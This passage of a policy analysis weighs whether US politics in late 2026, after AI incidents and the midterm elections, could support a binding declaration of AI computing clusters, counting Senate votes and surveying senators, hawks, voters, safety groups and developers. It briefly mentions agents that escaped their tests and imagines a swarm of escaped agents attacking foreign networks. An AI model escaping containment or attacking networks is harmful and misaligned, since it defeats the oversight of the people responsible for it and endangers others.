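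The administration also kept working with its preferred partners. On November 15 the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration at a meeting of the Pax Silica initiative. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes the declaration as a framework for protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The signatories could exchange cluster data with one another, but the declaration is meant to keep technology secure, and it may make them more reluctant to list their data centers for outsiders.

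### How far each step is from a declaration

The table compares the main measures with a binding compute declaration. Its entries on the legal force of the measures agreed with China are inferences from public statements.

| Measure | Who is bound | What is disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No developer has to take part | Advanced models, 30 days before release | The US government and some infrastructure operators |
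| White House Accord | Nobody by its own terms; six companies made public promises | Results of internal checks and outside audits | Each company's own board committee |
| Dialogue with China | Neither government, beyond a promise to meet | Views on risks, and probably testing practices | The other government |
| Incident channel | Neither government has announced a legal duty to use it | Serious incidents, still undefined | The other government |
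| Understanding on military AI | Neither government in any published text | Nothing | Nobody |
| Binding compute declaration | The states, and companies through domestic law | The large clusters on each state's territory or under its control | Other governments or an international body |

The incident channel comes closest to a declaration, because it is meant to carry specific facts from one government to the other. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American data center and began attacking Chinese networks, a useful warning might have to identify the data center so that Chinese engineers could block its traffic. That warning would disclose the location of one cluster, after an emergency and for a limited purpose, whereas a declaration would list every large cluster in advance.

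The channel is also easier to create, and a president could cite the 1963 hotline to Moscow as a precedent. Companies would not have to give the government a standing inventory of their chips. These advantages could make the channel acceptable to an administration that dislikes regulation, but they are also why it does not go far toward a declaration.

### A route to Beijing or only voluntary measures

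A more hopeful reading of these months is that the shock opened a way for Washington and Beijing to negotiate directly. In about two months the two governments announced a dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding on military AI, while the United States continued to reject global bodies. Their leaders met three times in 2026 by the end of November, which gave officials regular deadlines. In Shenzhen, Trump accepted a particular control with Xi despite his hostility to controls in general. If this administration ever makes a compute declaration, a direct exchange with China now looks more plausible than it did in 2025.

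It is less clear that the incidents caused this. Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May, and the September summit dealt with tariffs, coal and Iran as well as AI. The fact sheet's phrase "the next exchange" suggests that officials had begun talking about AI before they named the dialogue. The incident channel is most obviously connected to the events of July, but Bessent also justified the wider dialogue as a way to avoid misunderstandings, and both governments had reason to want that even without the incidents.

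The other reading is that Washington produced only voluntary measures. This is accurate for the Accord and the talks with China, and it fits the evidence on declarations better, because no step required anyone to disclose a cluster. But it leaves out the binding powers the administration did use. Export controls took Anthropic's models out of service for weeks and limited the chips China could buy or rent. Washington can impose, relax and lift such controls by itself, whereas binding declarations would entitle another government to information every year. The administration probably objects more to that lasting obligation than to compulsion itself.

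Four months is also a short time to judge the effect of a shock. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the United States took about 18 years to make its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Governments may not have that long to act on AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar complaint, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

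Pressure from the industry has continued. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of far more capable systems, and a House Democrat responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development. According to VOA, Wang wanted researchers to leave the "default path", which is another broad appeal about development, not a proposal for a register.

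Delay may make a declaration harder for Washington to accept. Bessent expects the American share of world computing power to rise from about 60% in 2025 to 80% by 2028, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Set To Command 80% Of Global Computing Power By 2028*. His 2025 figure is lower than the three-quarters that Chatham House gave for AI supercomputers alone. By his figures, the United States had 1.5 times as much computing power as the rest of the world in 2025 and would have four times as much in 2028, so the gap between what it disclosed and what it learned in return would widen.

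Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published text for the incident channel would show whether the two governments are moving toward exchanging facts about clusters, especially if it required warnings to name the data center involved.

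## The Senate after the 2026 midterms and the votes a treaty would need

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will take control in January. They will still need Republican votes to approve a treaty or pass most laws. President Trump, who rejects global governance of AI, stays in office until January 2029.

### The final count

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44. The 56 include independents who sit with the Democrats, such as Bernie Sanders of Vermont. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports that the party had not gained so many seats in a midterm election since 1958. Some published counts give Democrats fewer seats because they leave out Alaska, where Mary Peltola beat a Republican senator on November 17. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm briefing dated a week later, still lists 55 Democratic and 44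 Republican seats, a total of 99.

Democrats have 260 House seats and Republicans have 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on December 12 (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*), so the Democratic total could reach 262.

The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

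| Vote | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to an Article II treaty, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Cloture on a bill, Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Passing a bill, House | 218 | 260 | None |
| Overriding a veto, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto, House | 290 | 260 | 30, or 28 if Democrats win both runoffs |

### Why a law is closer than a treaty

A bill requiring companies to report their clusters would need the votes of four Republican senators to end debate. In the outgoing Senate, where Democrats held 47 seats, it would have needed 13. The House majority would also help pass such a bill, but the House does not vote on treaties.

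A treaty backed by every Democrat now needs 11 Republicans instead of 20. That is a quarter of the party's senators. More than half of Senate Republicans voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, is a closer comparison. The Senate approved it 71 to 26 in December 2010, when Democrats held 58 seats, and 13 Republicans voted for it.

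Two years later, however, only eight Republicans voted for a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities. It failed with 61 votes for and 38 against, although it largely followed existing American law. Its opponents argued that it threatened American sovereignty, which is also the administration's main argument against international rules for AI.

The nine new seats add fewer than nine votes for a treaty. Susan Collins of Maine, who will be replaced by the Democrat Troy Jackson, voted for both New START and the disability convention. If she would have supported a compute treaty as well, replacing her adds no vote. Democrats also won in Alaska, Iowa, Mississippi and Texas, all of which voted for Trump in 2024. New senators from those states may hesitate to support sending information about American companies to China, and each Democrat who votes no means the treaty needs one more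 Republican.

Trump can remove most of a reporting law's advantage over a treaty by vetoing it. To override him, Congress would need 11 Republican senators, as many as a treaty needs, and about 30 House Republicans. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). He has since sounded more flexible, saying in December that both sides wanted to make deals, but he was talking about health care and other subjects.

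Democrats could put a reporting duty into a bill that the president needs, such as an appropriations bill or the annual defense authorization. According to National Law Review (2026), AI measures without bipartisan support will probably depend on such bills. Trump could still veto the bill, as he did the defense authorization in December 2020. Congress overrode that veto because large majorities in both parties wanted the rest of the bill, and it would need similar support to override another.

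Chuck Schumer of New York, whom Senate Democrats chose as majority leader on December 1, will largely control which bills reach the floor. *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (Smith and Worcester, 2026) reports that he promised legislation on "costs, chaos, corruption", a list that did not include AI. He also said Democrats might use reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote threshold. Reconciliation would be of little use for requiring reports on chips, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and such a requirement would raise or spend almost no money.

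The Trump administration still conducts any treaty negotiations after the election, and Trump's advisers disagreed before the September summit about whether to negotiate with China on AI at all. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that top officials doubted whether anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Voters will choose a third of the Senate again in November 2028, before Trump leaves office, so the 56-to-44 Senate will probably never receive a treaty from any other president.

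If Trump did send the Senate a treaty, some Republicans who would reject a Democratic president's agreement with China might accept his. Some Democrats might suspect him of having given too much away, so not all 56 would be certain to vote for it.

### Senators who have asked for an agreement

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump, urging him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on the most advanced AI models. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes much of the letter. The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for testing models, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing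 the most advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

Verifying a pause would almost certainly involve computing clusters, but none of the quoted passages mentions chips, clusters or a register. The letter is good evidence that its signers want a verified agreement, but only indirect evidence that they would accept a compute declaration.

Trump had taken the opposite position the day before, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The White House did not immediately comment on the letter, according to Enikos' Greek account of *Politico*'s report.

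Two other senators have individually supported a treaty. Jon Ossoff of Georgia has called for an AI treaty and, in his November victory speech, attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley", MeriTalk reports. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and compared it to the nuclear agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev made in the 1980s, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

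Together, these three initiatives have the support of 17 to 19 senators, depending on whether Ossoff and Sanders also signed Van Hollen's letter, which is unconfirmed. Even 19 is 48 short of the 67 needed, and none of these senators is a Republican. The number will fall if any signers retire in January.

Van Hollen also challenged Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost by 38 votes to 12. That vote is poor evidence of what Democrats think about AI. Van Hollen argued mainly that voters wanted new leadership, and he expected no big disagreement over the party's first hundred days in power, according to NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026). Ossoff, who agrees with him that an AI agreement is needed, voted for neither candidate.

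Van Hollen's group asked for an agreement, while Schumer separately demanded tighter controls on chips, IANS reports. Democrats can support both, and both men signed the letter described in Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*. But the demands would conflict if China asked for looser chip controls in a negotiation, and Democrats would then have to choose between them.

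### The bills in Congress

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

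According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. A president who disagreed could probably ignore that policy.

The new department would monitor advanced AI systems at every stage. The summary does not describe a register of clusters, but officials could hardly enforce a pause on training without knowing who had enough chips to break it. The department would therefore probably collect much of the information that a compute declaration needs.

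The bill's penalties would probably make it hard to win four Republican votes. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

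Other bills have better prospects because they have sponsors in both parties. National Law Review names two, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. It is unconfirmed whether either bill or the 2027 defense authorization would require companies to report clusters or would order a study of verification. A study would be easier to pass than a reporting requirement, since it would require nothing of companies and would address the doubts Trump's own officials have expressed.

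Maria Cantwell of Washington state, who signed Van Hollen's letter, is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. That makes her the senator best placed to write a reporting law. Her own plan would require enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and reports of incidents. Those duties concern models and their failures, but a company reporting an incident might have to identify the data center where it happened. Cantwell could also add cluster reporting to such a bill as a technical provision, which might attract less opposition than a separate register.

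Several Democrats with national security roles have focused on how the administration makes its decisions. In August, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration with four colleagues, including Chris Coons of Delaware and Mark Kelly of Arizona. They asked it to explain its unpredictable oversight of advanced models and its standards for judging their risks (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Senators like these would probably want to see a domestic system working before they voted to share its results abroad.

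In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked House leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing the agents that had escaped their tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Some of the ten were Democrats, so the group is only a small start toward the 30 or so Republicans that an override would need.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want a federal technical agency to set standards, while others prefer licenses, liability or charters like those for banks. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said the day after the election that the party's first priority should include a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. A register of clusters could support any of these plans, which might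 help it gain support despite these disagreements, but its supporters would first have to persuade colleagues to take it up before the measures they prefer.

### What committees can do without the president

From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents without 60 votes or a presidential signature. Democratic leaders of House committees have already asked five AI developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, National Law Review reports.

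A committee could use the same powers to ask hyperscalers how many chips they have and where, and subpoena them if they refused. It would need a legitimate legislative purpose, and drafting a reporting law would probably qualify. The companies would bargain over confidentiality, as they did over the Commerce Department's proposed rule in 2024. They would have good reason to, since members of Congress have broad legal protection if they reveal information in the course of their official work. A closed session of an intelligence committee would be safer than an open one.

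The result would be a single snapshot of American clusters, outdated within months, but it would show how much work a register involves and whether companies' fears about secrecy are justified. Committee chairs could also ask GAO to study how two rival governments might check each other's lists, and neither step needs Republican votes.

### Republican critics of AI companies

Josh Hawley of Missouri is the Republican senator most willing to regulate AI companies. He has introduced a bill that would impose new liability on developers and operators, according to MeriTalk. In 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program. Since Hawley supports compulsory testing, he might well accept compulsory reports about the chips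 used for training.

Hawley's record on China is a reason to doubt that he would support a treaty. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology and joint AI research with China. He would have to change his position considerably to support an agreement that regularly gives Beijing a list of American data centers. He is willing to punish AI companies, but he remains suspicious of the Chinese government, and an exchange of lists would require some dealings with both.

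John Kennedy of Louisiana is another Republican critic of the companies, but his party is divided on the subject. Rand Paul of Kentucky, who generally opposes new federal powers, blocked one of Kennedy's bills. Such opposition affects time as well as votes, because much minor legislation passes the Senate only when nobody objects, and a single opponent can force the majority leader to spend days on a bill or drop it.

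Hawley and Kennedy are therefore plausible votes for a domestic reporting law, especially if Congress presents it as a way to hold large companies accountable. None of this evidence shows that either would support a treaty. Even if four such Republicans joined a united Democratic caucus, which would be enough for cloture, a treaty would still be seven votes short.

### China hawks

Senators who want a tougher policy toward China have the strongest national security reason to want information about China's AI computing clusters, but also the most reason to doubt a list that China supplies.

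In November 2025 Coons introduced a resolution to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China and preserve American "primacy" in AI. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) reports that Tom Cotton, who organized the Republican letter against the Iran deal in 2015, joined him as a sponsor. Earlier that year Cotton had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to locate exported chips. These senators already accept that Washington needs to track advanced chips, but only those in other countries.

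The new Congress will probably take more interest in chip controls. According to WilmerHale, Democrats have opened an investigation into the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, amid reports that the department paused a smuggling inquiry. James Talarico, the new Democratic senator from Texas, campaigned for stronger export controls. National Law Review lists such controls among the AI measures most likely to become law.

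Supporters of a declaration could argue that it would help expose smuggled chips. Most hawks would probably answer that intelligence agencies can look for those chips anyway, without telling China where American clusters are. Hawks could also argue that a declaration would make a false total from Beijing look respectable. A hawk who took the smuggling argument seriously would want a system for checking declarations before agreeing to exchange them.

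A domestic register of computing clusters might appeal to hawks more than an international exchange of declarations, because reports from American cloud companies could show which Chinese organizations rented their chips. A law written to identify those customers could win Republican votes and also build the system that a later president would need for an international declaration. Its sponsors might also forbid any transfer of the data to China, which would make that declaration harder.

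Newly elected Republicans show little sign of change. Jace Yarbrough of Texas, who will join the House, called AI a "new space race" in which the United States had to beat China. Someone with that view could support better intelligence on China's clusters, but would want to keep American information secret for the advantage it gives.

### Opponents of local data centers and public opinion

Voters worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with treaties. Candidates from both parties campaigned on jobs, children's use of chatbots and rising electricity bills that many people linked to data centers, according to WilmerHale. In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. MeriTalk, which reports these figures, does not give the full question or the sample size.

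The poll combined two subjects, so its results don't distinguish voters who fear losing control of AI from voters who dislike a nearby data center. It also measured how important the subjects were to voters, not which policies they wanted. Some may have wanted more data centers for the jobs or tax revenue.

An October survey that asked more directly about policy found that 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, according to National Law Review. This is encouraging for a domestic reporting law but much weaker evidence of support for a treaty, since a voter can want stricter rules for American companies and still object to giving China a list of their sites. A useful poll would describe what the United States would give and receive under the treaty and ask whether voters support it.

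Local opposition to data centers has reached the Senate. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress had passed laws protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill connects local opposition with fears about the technology itself, whereas most disputes over a particular site concern its noise, water use or effect on electricity prices.

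A county's vote against a data center does not show support for a compute declaration. If the company builds elsewhere in the US, the neighbors get what they wanted, but the total Washington would have to declare stays the same. A declaration would not lower anyone's electricity bill either. Local groups and treaty supporters both want to know where companies plan to build and how much power they will use, so they could cooperate on a public disclosure law. Hyperscalers would probably fight such a law harder than they would fight confidential reporting to the government.

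An open alliance between treaty supporters and local opponents of data centers could hurt both sides. The Los Angeles Times reported before the September summit that Trump had accused China of encouraging American opposition to data centers. Campaigners who ask for better local planning would not want their critics to link them to an agreement that requires Chinese consent. Trump has also said that AI projects are "GOLD" for the states that welcome them, so a Republican senator who supported the local opponents would already be contradicting him.

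The election may still have moved some Republicans. National Law Review suggests that a poor result could lead the party to reconsider its resistance to AI regulation, and a sizable share of Republican voters, 39%, call the subject important. If senators react, they will most likely start with electricity prices or children's safety, where voters can see a result before the next election.

### AI safety groups

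Among potential partners, only organizations that regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity have made proposals that clearly require cluster declarations. MIRI's draft treaty is one such proposal. These groups can offer senators technical advice and finished legal text. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, advised Sanders on his bill.

Several employees of AI developers endorsed the Sanders bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Such employees can explain to a committee how a company uses its chips, which officials and campaigners may not know.

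The aims of the groups promoting a declaration make it harder to recruit Republicans. Opponents would say that a declaration leads to bans and caps on training, and the groups would often agree. A senator who wanted only a confidential list of very large clusters might prefer to present it as an intelligence measure and avoid association with the groups. The groups would then have to choose between supporting a weaker agreement and holding out for one that stops dangerous development. Some would reasonably fear that a register without limits would give the public false confidence.

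They are probably most useful before there is a treaty to vote on. Research into how to check a list of declared clusters would address the administration's stated doubt about verification, and a hawkish senator could use the results without accepting the researchers' views about extinction.

### AI developers

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for the government to help develop ways to pace AI research across countries. According to Common Dreams, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China did not honor a slowdown. That concern is a reason to want verification, and possibly a register of Chinese clusters, and it would matter to senators who doubt campaigners but trust executives to know their own technology.

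The AI industry was divided over regulation in its election spending. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Both sides were mainly concerned with domestic rules, so their views on a declaration can't be inferred from the donations. But any reporting duty would have to begin with domestic rules, and a company can endorse international cooperation while one of its leaders funds candidates who favor light regulation at home.

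Republican senators would also notice who owned the chips. Developers rent much of their computing power, so a developer that supported declarations would partly be offering information that belonged to its suppliers. Amazon or Microsoft could object that their customers had no right to disclose it. A joint position from developers and cloud companies would be far more persuasive. Developers are among the cloud companies' largest customers, and they could ask for contracts that allow suppliers to report the clusters they rent to the US government in confidence. Senators could then consider a reporting law knowing that some of the companies it covered had already agreed to comply.
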